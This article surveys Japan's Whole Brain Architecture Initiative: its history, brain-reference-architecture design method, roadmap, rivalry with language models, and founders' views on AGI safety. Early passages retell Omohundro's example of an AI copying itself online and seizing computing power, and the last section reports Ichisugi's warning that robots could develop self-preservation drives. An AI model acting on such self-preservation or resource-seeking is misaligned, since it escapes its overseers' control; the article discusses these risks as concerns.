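# Japan's whole brain architecture movement and its ideas on AGI safety

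## How the movement began and the ideas it starts from

The whole brain architecture movement is a Japanese research effort to build artificial general intelligence by copying how the brain's parts fit together. It began in 2013 with talks between the researchers Yuji Ichisugi, Yutaka Matsuo and Hiroshi Yamakawa. It has had its own nonprofit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), since August 2015. Most of the work is engineering and neuroscience, but several members, especially Yamakawa and his colleague Koichi Takahashi, have also written at length about what may happen when AI outgrows human control.

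### Basic terms

Most AI programs do one kind of job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the wide range of problems a human can, including unfamiliar ones. Definitions differ slightly. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Baum requires only reasoning across a wide range of domains. Yamakawa emphasizes novelty. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he describes an intelligence that can solve problems its designers did not anticipate. Superintelligence is AI whose abilities far exceed those of humans in nearly every field.

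A neural network is a program made of many simple, linked units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. The links grow stronger or weaker as the program learns from examples. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers of these units. A language model is a deep network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

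Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values its makers or users intend. Many alignment researchers currently start with trained neural networks, mostly language models, and try to make them safe through training, testing, oversight and interpretation (working out what goes on inside the network). One reason for this work is existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

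Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Yamakawa took up this argument early, in a 2015 interview titled *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?* in Dentsu-ho, the magazine of the advertising group Dentsu. He retold the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of a machine whose only goal is to win at chess. The machine cannot go on learning chess without power, so it has a reason to keep itself running, for instance by placing copies of itself elsewhere on the internet. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which helps it win, though nobody gave it either of these aims. Yamakawa said that as means turn into ends in this way, hostility towards humanity could emerge as another goal. He concluded that it is dangerous to treat a capable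 AI as a tool and simply hand it an objective. He also agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people should study how to contain AI and design its values before it surpasses them.

### Copying the brain's organisation

Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the whole brain architecture (WBA) approach aims to create human-like AGI "by learning from the architecture of the entire brain". Engineers connect machine-learning modules, many of them neural networks, using the brain's wiring as a guide.

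People easily confuse the WBA approach with whole brain emulation, which is a different project. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, defines it as reverse-engineering a biological brain to reproduce its processes on another substrate, such as a computer. An emulation has to capture one particular brain in fine detail, because that detail distinguishes it from other brains. The WBA approach requires knowledge of which brain regions connect to which and roughly what each one does. A WBA system would acquire its contents later, through learning, so it would begin without any person's memories. Yamakawa argues for this approach on the grounds that general intelligence arises from many connected features produced by learning, and that engineers cannot separate those features by hand. The brain's division into regions gives engineers parts they can build and test individually.

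Emulation has its own literature and community. Carboncopies hosts work on a revision of the field's 2008 roadmap, and the announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a one-year project with more than 45 expert contributors from institutions such as MIT, Harvard and Google. WBAI's programme does not depend on that work succeeding.

### From a study group to a nonprofit

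Yamakawa took a degree in physics and then a doctorate in electronic engineering at the University of Tokyo, where he worked on neural networks that learn from rewards. He joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992 and spent years connecting and stacking networks. Around 2007 he took part in a project with the national research institute RIKEN that used brain experiments to study intuition in players of shogi, a Japanese game related to chess.

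Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho that in the summer of 2013 he began discussing with Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and Matsuo, of the University of Tokyo, whether advances in deep learning and neuroscience had made brain-like AI feasible. By the end of the year they had started the Whole Brain Architecture Study Group. The chairman of Dwango, a Japanese internet company, became interested after attending its third meeting, and in 2014 Dwango set up an artificial intelligence laboratory with Yamakawa as director. Yamakawa announced that the nonprofit would be founded in the autumn of 2015, but it was founded that August.

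The movement began when it did because deep learning had let researchers match at least some artificial networks to the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception and thought. In 2017, Yamakawa estimated that deep learning could partly explain about half of the neocortex's roughly 14 billion neurons. "Partly explain" is a loose standard, and the estimate shows how the founders saw their chances more than how far neuroscience had progressed. It also shows why they thought of AGI as a matter of assembling parts, some of which already existed.

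Takahashi, WBAI's vice-chair, worked on BriCA, WBAI's software for linking modules into a larger system, and later wrote some of the movement's most detailed work on how a world with many AIs might develop. Naoya Arakawa wrote *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2016) with Yamakawa to introduce the organisation to an international audience. The paper describes the organisation's purpose as supporting research towards AI with human-like cognitive abilities through study of the brain's entire architecture.

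### Harmony and openness

WBAI's stated vision is a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity. Its mission is to develop whole brain architecture openly, so that human-friendly AGI becomes a public good. Its values are "Study, Imagine and Build", which cover expertise, public dialogue and open collaboration. Yamakawa also expects AI designed to think like a human to be easier to communicate with, which would matter for safety.

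In a post excerpted on the Japanese bookmarking site Hatena, WBAI corrected a report in the newspaper Nikkei. The report had given the impression that only participants in the research would get access to the resulting AI, but WBAI said its policy was to publish its technology in full. It also objected to being described as a joint body of industry and universities. Its officers had their main jobs at Dwango, the University of Tokyo and national institutes such as RIKEN, but an independent board and steering committee set its policy, and it kept separate accounts.

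Full publication is in tension with an argument about existential risk that Yamakawa gave the Future of Life Institute. He contrasted a large field full of people with bamboo spears, who are very unlikely to wipe each other out, with a small room full of bombs, where it makes no difference who sets one off. Ten people in the room can watch and trust each other, but ten billion people who could each destroy everyone cannot. New weapons tend to come before the defences against them, so he thought there would inevitably be periods when the power to destroy humanity exceeded the power to protect it.

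If that is right, giving everyone the most capable technology seems likely to increase the number of people who could do serious harm. The argument for openness is that without it, a few owners will keep the benefits and the control. Yamakawa shared this concern. He expected AI to widen the gap between those who profit from it and those who do not, and he thought that gap could lead to war. Which danger is greater depends on how quickly defences catch up with the technology, and Yamakawa did not estimate that.

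### Surveys of AGI projects

WBAI belongs to a field that extends beyond the best-known companies. In 2017, Baum counted 45 AGI projects in the first survey to examine their ethics, risk and policy. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They counted 72 projects in 37 countries, according to a submission by The Millennium Project to the United Nations. Both totals are lower bounds, and the increase is a poor measure of growth because the second survey included many projects that the first had missed.

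Both surveys relied on information that projects had published, and a project's stated goals may differ from its real ones. Most corporate projects did not name profit as a goal, although many presumably seek it. The same caution applies to WBAI, a nonprofit whose stated goals are clearly humanitarian. It has engaged with safety since its founding year, when Yamakawa described its work to Dentsu-ho as developing general AI "while considering safety". Two years later he said that it was not at all too early for safety research and that he would like to see several methods for calculating the existential risk from AGI.

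In 2017 WBAI helped produce the Japanese translation of the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short guidelines on research, ethics and long-term issues that the Future of Life Institute had published that February. WBAI wrote that the principles had greatly influenced its own philosophy. Yamakawa also pointed to the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Under their ninth article, future AI should follow the same ethical principles as the people who make it. Translating and endorsing such documents is not safety testing, and a survey of stated positions cannot measure how much a project tests whether its systems are safe.

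### Early ideas about life with superintelligence

Asked in 2017 about the odds of human-level AGI within ten years, Yamakawa replied that the average estimate among people around WBAI was 2030. He thought progress would then speed up sharply, because AGIs could work as AI researchers and their makers could run great numbers of them around the clock. Writers on AI often call this speedup the technological singularity. Yamakawa preferred to think of it as an era of years or decades. He hoped for what he called a soft singularity, which people would notice only after it had ended and which would leave no large group worse off.

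Yamakawa had already said in 2015 that advanced AI should hold two goals above all others, the happiness of all and the survival of humanity, and should settle conflicts between them. He saw such a conflict in how alike people should be. People who are much alike may live together more happily, but a uniform population is easier to wipe out. Diversity protects the species, but it requires individuals to act differently from the group, which is often hard for them. Yamakawa wanted AI to help find the right balance, whereas a human designer might try to fix it in advance. His approach leaves a great deal of moral judgement to the AI and assumes that it already cares about both goals in the right way.

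By 2017 this picture was called an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", in which augmented humans live among various public AIs. Yamakawa said that no human would fully understand this system, but that humans could still control its basic direction. He did not explain how they would control something they could not fully understand. His later work considers survival after humans lose that control.

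He added, as a very personal view, that he wanted "surviving intelligence" to be preserved. He suggested that if humanity one day lived alongside intelligent extraterrestrials, people would come to care about their survival too, and the dominant values might widen from the survival of the human race to the survival of intelligence. This step is uncomfortable for anyone who worries mainly about human extinction, because a world where machines thrive and no people remain could satisfy the wider value.

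In December 2019, Yamakawa proposed on social media that the singularity might mark the limit of life's evolutionary strategy, which he described as independent units diversifying and competing locally. The evolutionary linguist Kazuo Okanoya and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase were among those who joined the debate. A seminar on the world after the singularity followed in March 2020.

### WBAI's activities and its size today

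WBAI regularly holds study meetings that bring neuroscientists and AI researchers together, and short hackathons where participants build software together. The fourteenth study meeting, held in May 2016 in a Tokyo hall provided by Panasonic, covered models of the neocortex that might go beyond deep learning. A more recent event explored how brain science and foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots, might lead to AGI. For the second hackathon, held over three days at Keio University, WBAI supplied a simple brain-like prototype connected to a virtual world in a game engine, and the teams built on it.

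In July 2024 WBAI held its first international workshop, a free online event in the evening. In the invitation, *1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, Yamakawa announced a keynote by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, four talks, and a tutorial on preparing brain data as design specifications for human-like AI.

WBAI also gives an annual Incentive Award for contributions to brain-inspired AGI. Yamakawa's *Calling for Applications* offered the 2025 winners a certificate and 50,000 yen (roughly 330 US dollars) for work from the previous five years. The two winners that year were Meysam Hashemi of Aix-Marseille University, who had helped build a "virtual brain twin", a computer model fitted to an individual patient's brain connections, and Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, who uses embodied agents and whole-brain data to reverse-engineer natural intelligence. The prize was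 the same in the next round. Yamakawa (2026), in *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, extended the deadline to the end of May because the application form had stopped working properly, and planned the ceremony for an eleventh symposium in the summer or autumn.

Public fundraising has been on a similar scale. WBAI ran a monthly subscription on academist, a Japanese crowdfunding site for research, from October 2022 to October 2025. The page for the progress report by ymkw (2024), *2024年5月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告*, shows seven supporters, 35 progress reports and subscriptions of 330 to 3,300 yen a month. Even if all seven had paid the highest rate, they would have contributed 23,100 yen a month, less than half of one Incentive Award. That figure excludes help in kind, such as Panasonic's hall, and the salaries that universities and institutes pay to WBAI's researchers. In 2025 and 2026 WBAI was still organising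 meetings and prizes for work done mostly elsewhere.

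## Designing AGI from the organisation of the brain

### Why restrict the search

AI researchers have many mechanisms that work on limited problems, such as networks that recognise images and programs that learn from reward, but no single theory that covers all of intelligence. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, therefore treats building AGI as a problem of combining these mechanisms. Each choice of mechanisms and way of connecting them is a possible design, and he argues that the set of all such designs, which he calls the design space, is too large to search by trial and error. The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, so engineers who consider only designs that resemble it have much less to search and should reach AGI sooner.

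Yamakawa thought that researchers were unlikely to build a system flexible enough for unknown problems by tuning programs for one limited problem after another. They could also let computers search the design space automatically, but he judged that enough computing power would be hard to secure for the time being. He accepted that machine intelligence need not obey biological limits, but a brain-like design appealed to him because it would save effort and because researchers with different theories could agree on it as a milestone.

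The brain proves that general intelligence can exist in a physical system, but not that designs close to the brain are the easiest to build. Evolution had to work with living cells, so some features of the brain may contribute nothing to intelligence. The argument also assumes, as Yamakawa states openly, that engineers can reproduce the brain's functions by combining machine-learning devices that each have a well-defined job. If the brain's abilities depend on details that such devices leave out, a design could resemble the brain's organisation and still lack those abilities.

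At first the movement had this argument but no method. In *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化*, the University of Tokyo's press release for the 2021 paper, Yamakawa described three problems that had become clear over several years. Few people know both neuroscience and software development, and training more of them is hard. Findings about the whole brain are too extensive for one person to turn into a design. Developers also have to choose how much of the brain's detail to copy.

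Yamakawa's answer to the shortage of people was to divide the labour. People who know neuroscience write a brain reference architecture (BRA), a standard description of brain wiring paired with hypotheses about what each part computes. Programmers then use the BRA as an ordinary software specification, so they don't need to understand the brain in depth. He calls this BRA-driven development.

### How much detail to copy

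A design could copy only the brain's large structures, such as the neocortex, the cerebellum and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Yamakawa considers this too coarse, because it provides too little detail to guide the reproduction of what the brain does. At the other extreme, a design could include the chemistry inside each neuron, but that would complicate the work and the program would need a lot of computing power. He chose the mesoscopic level between these extremes, which describes groups of neurons and the connections between them.

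The smallest unit at this level is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons of mostly the same type in the same brain region. Yamakawa justifies this limit by analogy with software, where two components that exchange a value must treat it as the same type of data. Similarly, a receiving neuron identifies a sending neuron's type biochemically, where it touches the tip of the sender's axon, the fibre that carries signals out of the cell. The receiver cannot distinguish between senders of the same type from the same region, so their combined activity can be represented as a single variable in a program.

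The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023, revised April 2024) separates two ideas within this definition. The first is that the neurons in a uniform circuit all encode the same type of meaning. The second, which the guide labels a hypothesis, is that a specific cell type in a specific region identifies such a group. Yamakawa supports the hypothesis with examples from well-studied regions, where the variables in computational models match such groups. The match may not hold everywhere. If neurons of one type carried several kinds of information, the specification would give programmers one variable where the brain has several.

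### Wiring and functions

The first half of a BRA is the brain information flow (BIF), a map of the brain's wiring drawn as a directed graph. Each point in the graph is a circuit, and each arrow is a connection representing a bundle of axons. A circuit may be a single uniform circuit, the whole visual cortex or a loop through several regions, and circuits may overlap. A connection can end at any circuit but must start from a uniform circuit, so that the map always shows which type of cell is sending the signal.

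Designers can also record how many neurons a circuit has, whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, and roughly how many axons make up a connection. The number of axons limits how much information the connection can carry, which gives a clue to what the parts at each end might be computing. The BIF does not describe any particular task, which Yamakawa sees as an advantage because the same wiring serves the brain in everything it does.

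No complete map of the human brain exists at this level, so WBAI assembles one from several species. The neocortex data come mainly from humans and other apes, and much of the rest comes from rodents. Yamakawa found no comprehensive count of human neurons by region, but such counts existed for mice. Designers can estimate the size of a connection by combining these counts with data on where mouse neurons send their axons. He describes the resulting map as chimeric, meaning that it mixes several species. WBAI calls it a hypothesis about human anatomy, so even the wiring half of a BRA contains some guesswork.

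The other half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD), which shows what each part might compute. It adapts a type of diagram from the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for planning software. Each component in the HCD corresponds to a circuit in the BIF, and each dependency between components corresponds to a connection. Yamakawa calls the diagram hypothetical because nobody can guarantee that the brain works that way.

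Designers can attach several HCDs to the same circuit, even if the HCDs contradict each other. Neuroscientists often have rival explanations that they cannot yet rule out, and Yamakawa does not want to narrow the search too early by choosing one. But each additional explanation gives developers another design to try, and the method is meant to reduce the number of designs they have to try.

### A worked example from the basal ganglia

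Yamakawa illustrates the two diagrams with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help animals choose actions and learn from reward. Neuroscientists had already compared these structures with actor-critic learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. One part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. After each step, the program corrects both parts using the difference between the prediction and what happened, which is called the temporal-difference (TD) error.

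In the BIF, one uniform circuit is the matrix of the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia. In the HCD, it corresponds to a component that calculates the value of each possible action. Another uniform circuit, the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc), has neurons that release dopamine and corresponds to the component that calculates the TD error. The connection that carries dopamine out of the SNc corresponds to the link that carries the TD error out of that component.

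The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the program receives a reward of 1. It had given its situation a value of 0.4, and it gives the next situation a value of 0.5. The discount is 0.9, which means that value one step in the future counts for nine-tenths of value now. The calculation is:

TD error = reward + (discount × next value) − current value

TD error = 1 + (0.9 × 0.5) − 0.4 = 1.05

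The error of 1.05 is positive, so things went better than the program predicted. The program raises the value of the earlier situation and becomes more likely to repeat the action. If it corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error, the value rises from 0.4 to 0.505. On this account of the brain, the dopamine signal would carry the error. A programmer can write the component from the formula and the diagram without knowing anything about dopamine.

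The basal ganglia are an unusually easy case because researchers had a good theory of their function before anyone drew an HCD. No such theory exists for most of the brain, so designers need a way to produce hypotheses.

### From wiring to hypotheses

Neuroscientists often work out what neurons do by finding activity that goes along with something they can observe. Place cells, for example, fire when an animal is in a particular place. This approach works best near the senses and muscles, or where activity clearly tracks behaviour. In most of the brain, neurons respond to a mixture of things that is hard to interpret. Researchers know much more about the brain's wiring, at least in rodents, so Yamakawa developed a method that starts from the wiring. Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID), as he named it, has three steps.

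1. Designers choose a brain region and decide what job it does as a whole. At the same time they record its wiring as a BIF and check that at least one component diagram could turn the region's inputs into its outputs.
2. They break the job down into smaller functions that fit the wiring, in as many ways as they can think of. Each result is a candidate HCD.
3. They reject candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or biological development, and attach the remaining ones to the BIF.

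WBAI's later guide makes choosing the region and its job a separate step, and designers finish by checking the data and submitting it for review. The guide also recommends choosing a fairly large region. A small region has simple wiring that many functions would fit, so designers could rule out few of them. If only one candidate is left because the designers proposed too few, they should think of more.

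An example in the guide shows how loosely wiring can determine function. In a circuit with reciprocal inhibition, groups of neurons suppress each other, and the circuit switches between output patterns depending on its input. It does this wherever it sits in the brain, and WBAI calls such a built-in ability a capability. A designer might use the circuit to choose between two actions, with the stronger input winning. Choosing an action is a requirement, a job the designer assigns because the larger system needs it. The same circuit could do other jobs. To justify the assignment, the designer must show that the signals entering and leaving the circuit make sense as options and choices. WBAI records capabilities and requirements separately in another diagram, the function realization graph, so that readers can see where each claim came from.

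SCID treats the brain somewhat like a machine designed for a purpose. Yamakawa defends this by arguing that evolution has shaped the brain, so its mechanisms often serve a purpose. That is reasonable for a whole region but less certain for each small part, and a wrong hypothesis could survive the third step because nobody has done the experiment that would refute it. The guide also allows designers to invent a temporary uniform circuit where the anatomy does not provide a suitable one, which means the designer supplies a constraint that should have come from the brain.

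### Building and combining the software

Machine-learning components often behave in ways their designers did not intend, and they quickly become harder to control when several are connected. Yamakawa therefore proposes stub-driven development. Programmers first build the complete system from stubs, which are simple components that follow fixed rules. They then gradually replace the stubs with learning components and adjust the system towards the behaviour in the HCD. In a model of the basal ganglia, for example, a fixed rule could choose the actions at first, and a learning component could replace it later. Programmers can use ordinary deep-learning platforms such as PyTorch, or WBAI's own BriCA, which allows for brain regions not all working in step.

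This produces software for one task at a time, because each HCD describes how a region performs a particular job. An AGI has to apply what it learns in one task to another. Yamakawa's solution is merge development. Suppose two teams build programs for different tasks, and some intermediate components in one program do similar things to components in the other. Without a shared plan, the teams may not notice. If both use the same BIF, they can see that the components correspond to the same brain circuits, then keep whichever version is more faithful to the brain or write a new one that combines the strengths of both.

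Much of the system's generality would have to come from merging components, which Yamakawa described in 2021 as something for the future. Teams can use the shared map to identify which components to combine, but it doesn't show how to combine them. Two components can correspond to the same circuit and still store information in incompatible ways, so keeping the more faithful one could break the task the other was built for.

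### Testing how brain-like the software is

Software can drift away from the brain as developers change it to make it work, so Yamakawa wants them to check it repeatedly. One check, which he calls adequacy, compares the BRA with neuroscience. As a rule, each anatomical claim needs support from at least one peer-reviewed article, and each HCD must describe a mechanism that could do the region's job. The other check, fidelity, compares the software with the BRA. Yamakawa lists four ways to measure it:

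- structural similarity, or how well the layout of the software matches the BIF;
- functional similarity, or how well a component's behaviour during a task matches the HCD;
- activity reproducibility, or how well a component reproduces features of real neural activity, such as its timing;
- performance, or how well the whole system does its tasks.

He also suggests deliberately damaging part of the software and comparing the result with the effects of brain injury or mental illness. This is a demanding test, since a program could match healthy behaviour without working like the brain, but it would then be less likely to fail in the same way as a patient.

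A program can do well on one measurement and badly on another, since it may perform very well with no resemblance to the brain, or have the right layout and be useless. Yamakawa does not say how much fidelity is enough or how to weigh one measurement against another. He acknowledges that the method covers structure more fully than behaviour, although people will judge an AGI by what it does, and he calls better tests of behaviour an important future task.

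### What researchers have built

The first HCD from the SCID method concerned path integration, the ability to keep track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, which an animal can use to find its way back in the dark. The researchers used the method to identify the part of the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, that could be responsible. Yamakawa presents this as an early success. It shows that the method can produce a testable claim about a specific place in the brain. The claim rests on matching a function to known anatomy and is a hypothesis, like any other HCD.

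Akira Taniguchi, a roboticist at Ritsumeikan University, extended this work with Ayako Fukawa and Yamakawa in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021). A probabilistic generative model describes how hidden causes produce observations. Here the hidden cause is the robot's position, and the observations come from its camera and movements. The robot can estimate where it is by working backwards from these observations. The model also sorts places into categories and combines two streams of information that reach the hippocampus through different parts of the entorhinal cortex.

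The researchers had to change the brain's layout because brain circuits are full of loops, and the arrows in this type of model cannot form a loop. They sorted the connections into those that generate predictions and those that work backwards from observations, and let some of them point to the next moment in time. The final program still follows the anatomy but is not a close copy of it.

A later team, which also included Taniguchi and Yamakawa, tested a version of the model on a simulated mobile robot. According to Akira Taniguchi (2025), in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, it estimated the robot's position better than conventional models did. It also coped with the kidnapped robot problem, in which a robot is moved without warning and has to work out where it is. This is the clearest case of a design from the programme outperforming existing methods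 at a useful task, but Taniguchi still lists validation on real-world robots among the steps ahead. This version also combined a learned model of the environment with an established method of making maps, so a comparison with conventional models cannot separate the effect of the brain-like layout from the effect of combining two good techniques. The task was navigation, so the result is not evidence about general intelligence.

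Researchers have applied the method to other abilities. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) deals with how listeners divide speech into sounds and words. Taniguchi and colleagues also merged separate BRA datasets for the hippocampus and the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. They want to build a robot that takes something like emotion into account when it chooses a route. The merger is a small test of whether descriptions from different projects fit together. The team had combined the specifications but had not yet written the program or built the robot.

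The most ambitious design is the whole brain probabilistic generative model (WB-PGM). Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues introduced it in *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) as a plan for robots that develop through experience, as children do. Each brain region would have its own generative model, and the models would exchange probabilities. Suppose a robot sees a soft toy and hears someone name it. The vision module estimates what kind of object it is and sends that estimate to the language module, which revises it using the words and sends it back. After several exchanges, each module has learned from information that only the other received directly.

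An earlier prototype from 2019 combined modules for forming concepts, learning language and learning from reward. Its designers based it on rough descriptions of large brain regions, and Taniguchi's 2025 presentation lists connecting it to BRA-driven development as the next step. The prototype shows that such modules can learn together, but not that a detailed plan of the brain makes them learn better. The journal version of the proposal, *A whole brain probabilistic generative model* (2022), describes the reasons for the approach, the state of the individual modules and the challenges ahead.

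To make large systems easier to build, *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2025) proposed a framework that takes developers from design to testing. For each uniform circuit, developers choose either a model that imitates the electrical spikes of real neurons, which is closer to biology, or a more abstract neural network, which needs less computing power. They then test the system's task performance, its resemblance to neural activity, its structure and its behaviour after simulated damage. BITS turns most of the 2021 ideas about fidelity into a procedure. The researchers' summary reports no results from a finished system, so it is not yet evidence that the procedure works on a large scale.

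### The roadmap and the position in 2026

In 2017, Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that researchers would first reproduce some functions at the level of behaviour, then do the same for the rest of the brain, and finally integrate everything. His 2021 roadmap puts more of the planning first. It begins with a BIF, then HCDs, and then integrated software, each covering almost the whole brain. Researchers would then run the software in a virtual environment and look for designs with general intelligence, while updating the constraints as neuroscience advances. Yamakawa thought something might still be missing at that stage, but that it would be easier to identify by then.

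The 2021 paper sets no dates for these milestones. The closest thing to a target is the 2030 forecast for human-level AGI that Yamakawa relayed in 2017. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues were still planning the architecture's completion in 2023, when they published *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*.

The work on wiring has advanced furthest. According to WBAI's guide, a BIF dataset called WholeBIF exists for the entire brain, and designers use it as a starting point, adding missing circuits and connections. *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024), written the same year WBAI revised the guide, states that covering the whole brain would require techniques for extracting anatomy automatically from scientific papers. Both statements can be true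 if WholeBIF is broad but lacks detail in many places. They also suggest that reading the literature by hand had become a bottleneck.

Researchers are producing the functional hypotheses one region at a time. They submit BRA data for review through BRAES, an online editorial system built by WBAI, and can present it at WBAI's international workshops. The University of Tokyo's *Publications* includes a July 2024 data paper on part of one area of the hippocampus. The combined hippocampus and amygdala dataset followed in February 2025. Careful work on this scale is valuable to neuroscientists, but the brain has many regions, and Yamakawa wants several competing hypotheses for each.

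Integrated software for the whole brain is further away. In November 2025, Taniguchi still listed scaling up and the link with WBAI's roadmap among the current challenges. His other tasks included replacing older modules with newer types of network and getting modules to exchange information in real time. On this evidence, at the start of 2026 the programme had a rough map of the brain's wiring, hypotheses for some regions and working models of a few functions. The final stage, in which researchers run a complete system to search for general intelligence, had not begun.

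### The challenge from language models

Yamakawa's argument about speed depends on a comparison with other routes to AGI. In 2021 he mentioned OpenAI's "remarkable language model results" only in passing, in a list of other projects. Language models have since become far more capable and are now used for a wide range of work, including some robotics. Taniguchi himself belongs to a team that uses one to plan a robot's actions when someone asks it to bring a cup to the kitchen.

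The developers of these models trained a general type of network on a very large scale, without starting from a map of the brain. They did not have to decide in advance which module would do which job, because the network developed its own internal organisation during training. This weakens part of Yamakawa's argument. The space of possible designs may be as large as he thought, but developers made progress without searching through combinations of specialised parts. Restricting the search to brain-like designs can still be useful, but it no longer looks necessary for rapid progress towards general abilities.

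*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) tests whether brain structure can improve language models, in three existing models that handle images or other media as well as text. It uses a map of real brain networks to decide how information should pass to specialised parts of each model, known as experts. All three models did better with this routing than with uniform routing, which ignores the brain's divisions. The gains were 1.14 to 1.91 percentage points on 2,362 questions, or about 27 to 45 more correct answers.

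The researchers also tried rotated versions of the brain map. The real map did better in all three models, but in one of them the difference could easily have been chance. In another, the real map beat all 20 random maps. The brain's organisation therefore seems to contain some information useful to an AI system, beyond the benefit of having any map at all. However, the gain was small, and the models had acquired most of their ability before the researchers added the map. The experiment also did not test a system built from a BRA from the beginning, so it does not show whether such a system would do better.

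Neuroscientists face a similar question about whether models of the brain need anatomical data. Shigeo Okabe of RIKEN leads the core group of a Japanese programme building a "digital brain", a mathematical model of brain function that was originally meant to be based on data about anatomy and physiology. In a May 2026 presentation to a government committee, *中核拠点におけるデジタル脳研究の今後の在り方について*, Okabe reported that researchers can design models that help predict brain function without basing them on such data. If anatomy is optional even for predicting what the brain does, it is harder to argue that engineers need it to build intelligence. Okabe added that the inner workings of many newer predictive models are increasingly difficult to see. A BRA has an advantage here because its designers state what each component is supposed to do.

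### How the researchers have responded

Yuji Ichisugi, one of the movement's founders, wrote *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture that acquires control programs* with Naoto Takahashi and other colleagues. They argue that if more researchers pursued their approach, it would make possible a human-like intelligence that extensions of current language models could not reach. They describe their work as complementary to Yamakawa's BRA-driven development. His method builds up a detailed plan of the whole brain, whereas they want to produce, as soon as possible, a small demonstration that would convince people at a glance that brain-like AGI is feasible.

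Their design centres on a set of rules for action, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex. About five times a second, the system would choose one rule based on its current goal and the contents of a small working memory. The rule might move the robot's body or change that memory. Reasoning would be a chain of these memory changes, and the system would learn useful rules through reward. It could also reuse a routine from one task in another. The team expects this to help with unfamiliar problems, which the system could solve by combining routines it has already learned.

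Ichisugi and colleagues have tested the individual techniques but have not yet integrated them, though they believe they can. They acknowledge that their current method of reasoning is inefficient, and they have suspended work on scaling up their model of the cortex to concentrate on other parts of the demonstration. Their prediction about language models could be right, but they offer no direct comparison to support it. A convincing comparison would give both kinds of system the same unfamiliar tasks and account for how much data and computing power each had used.

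Taniguchi's response is more open to combining the approaches. He points out that large models for robots need a lot of data and computing power, and that a single model still cannot do everything. He also proposes using newer networks, including the transformers behind language models, as modules within a brain-like system. It is unclear where a language model would belong on a map of the brain, since it might correspond only to the language areas but can do many things that people do with other regions. Taniguchi asks whether language models resemble the brain in structure, whether they learn as efficiently, and whether researchers could make them more brain-like.

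Other researchers in the movement have brought language technology into their work. The 2023 publications include a database that uses dialogue prompts to extract descriptions of brain connections from scientific papers. The University of Tokyo also lists a proposed roadmap for making interaction with language models emotionally richer, based on how the amygdala handles fear and motivation. Language models could speed up the mapping that has held back BRA-driven development if they can help researchers read the literature.

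Some reasons for building a brain-like AI would hold even if a language model had become generally intelligent years earlier. Yamakawa had long expected such an AI to communicate more easily with people, and he also suggested using it to study mental illness and cognitive impairment. In his more recent work, he sees it as a possible intermediary between humans and other AIs. It would have to resemble the human mind closely to serve these purposes, which makes the unfinished tests of fidelity more important.

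## Whether a brain-like AGI would be safer

In the unabridged interview, Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa gave two reasons besides speed for copying the brain. He said the AGI would have "an affinity for humans" and that all of humanity would share it. His co-founder Ichisugi had written less reassuringly about the same kind of machine three years earlier.

### Ichisugi's 2014 paper

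Ichisugi (2014), in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that engineers could build AGI by working out how the brain's main organs cooperate. Incomplete computational models of those organs already existed. He rejected the idea that the brain depends on some undiscovered principle, which he compared to vitalism, the old belief that living things contain a special force. In his view, the brain performs so well because evolution has built knowledge of the real world into it, and neuroscience can help engineers identify that knowledge. He thought such machines could make up for the productivity that countries lose as their populations age, and could make humanity enormously rich if societies shared the wealth properly and solved the problem of limited resources.

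Ichisugi expected an artificial brain to solve problems about as well as a human, but its speed and memory would depend only on how much its owner spent on hardware. It would also have no natural lifespan and could easily alter and copy itself, which he called a source of serious danger. To stop a robot from falling over, engineers would probably make physical shocks unpleasant for it, and he warned that this could grow into a desire for self-preservation. He wanted engineers to keep this desire no stronger than necessary and to put serving people first.

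He proposed two rules. The first is that robots on the market should have only the strength, learning ability and reasoning ability they need. It is based on inherent safety, the machine-design principle of reducing the hazard itself, for example by giving a machine less kinetic energy. The second is to regulate the development, manufacture and possession of highly intelligent robots as potentially hazardous objects and weapons. He meant these rules to reduce both accidents and deliberate misuse.

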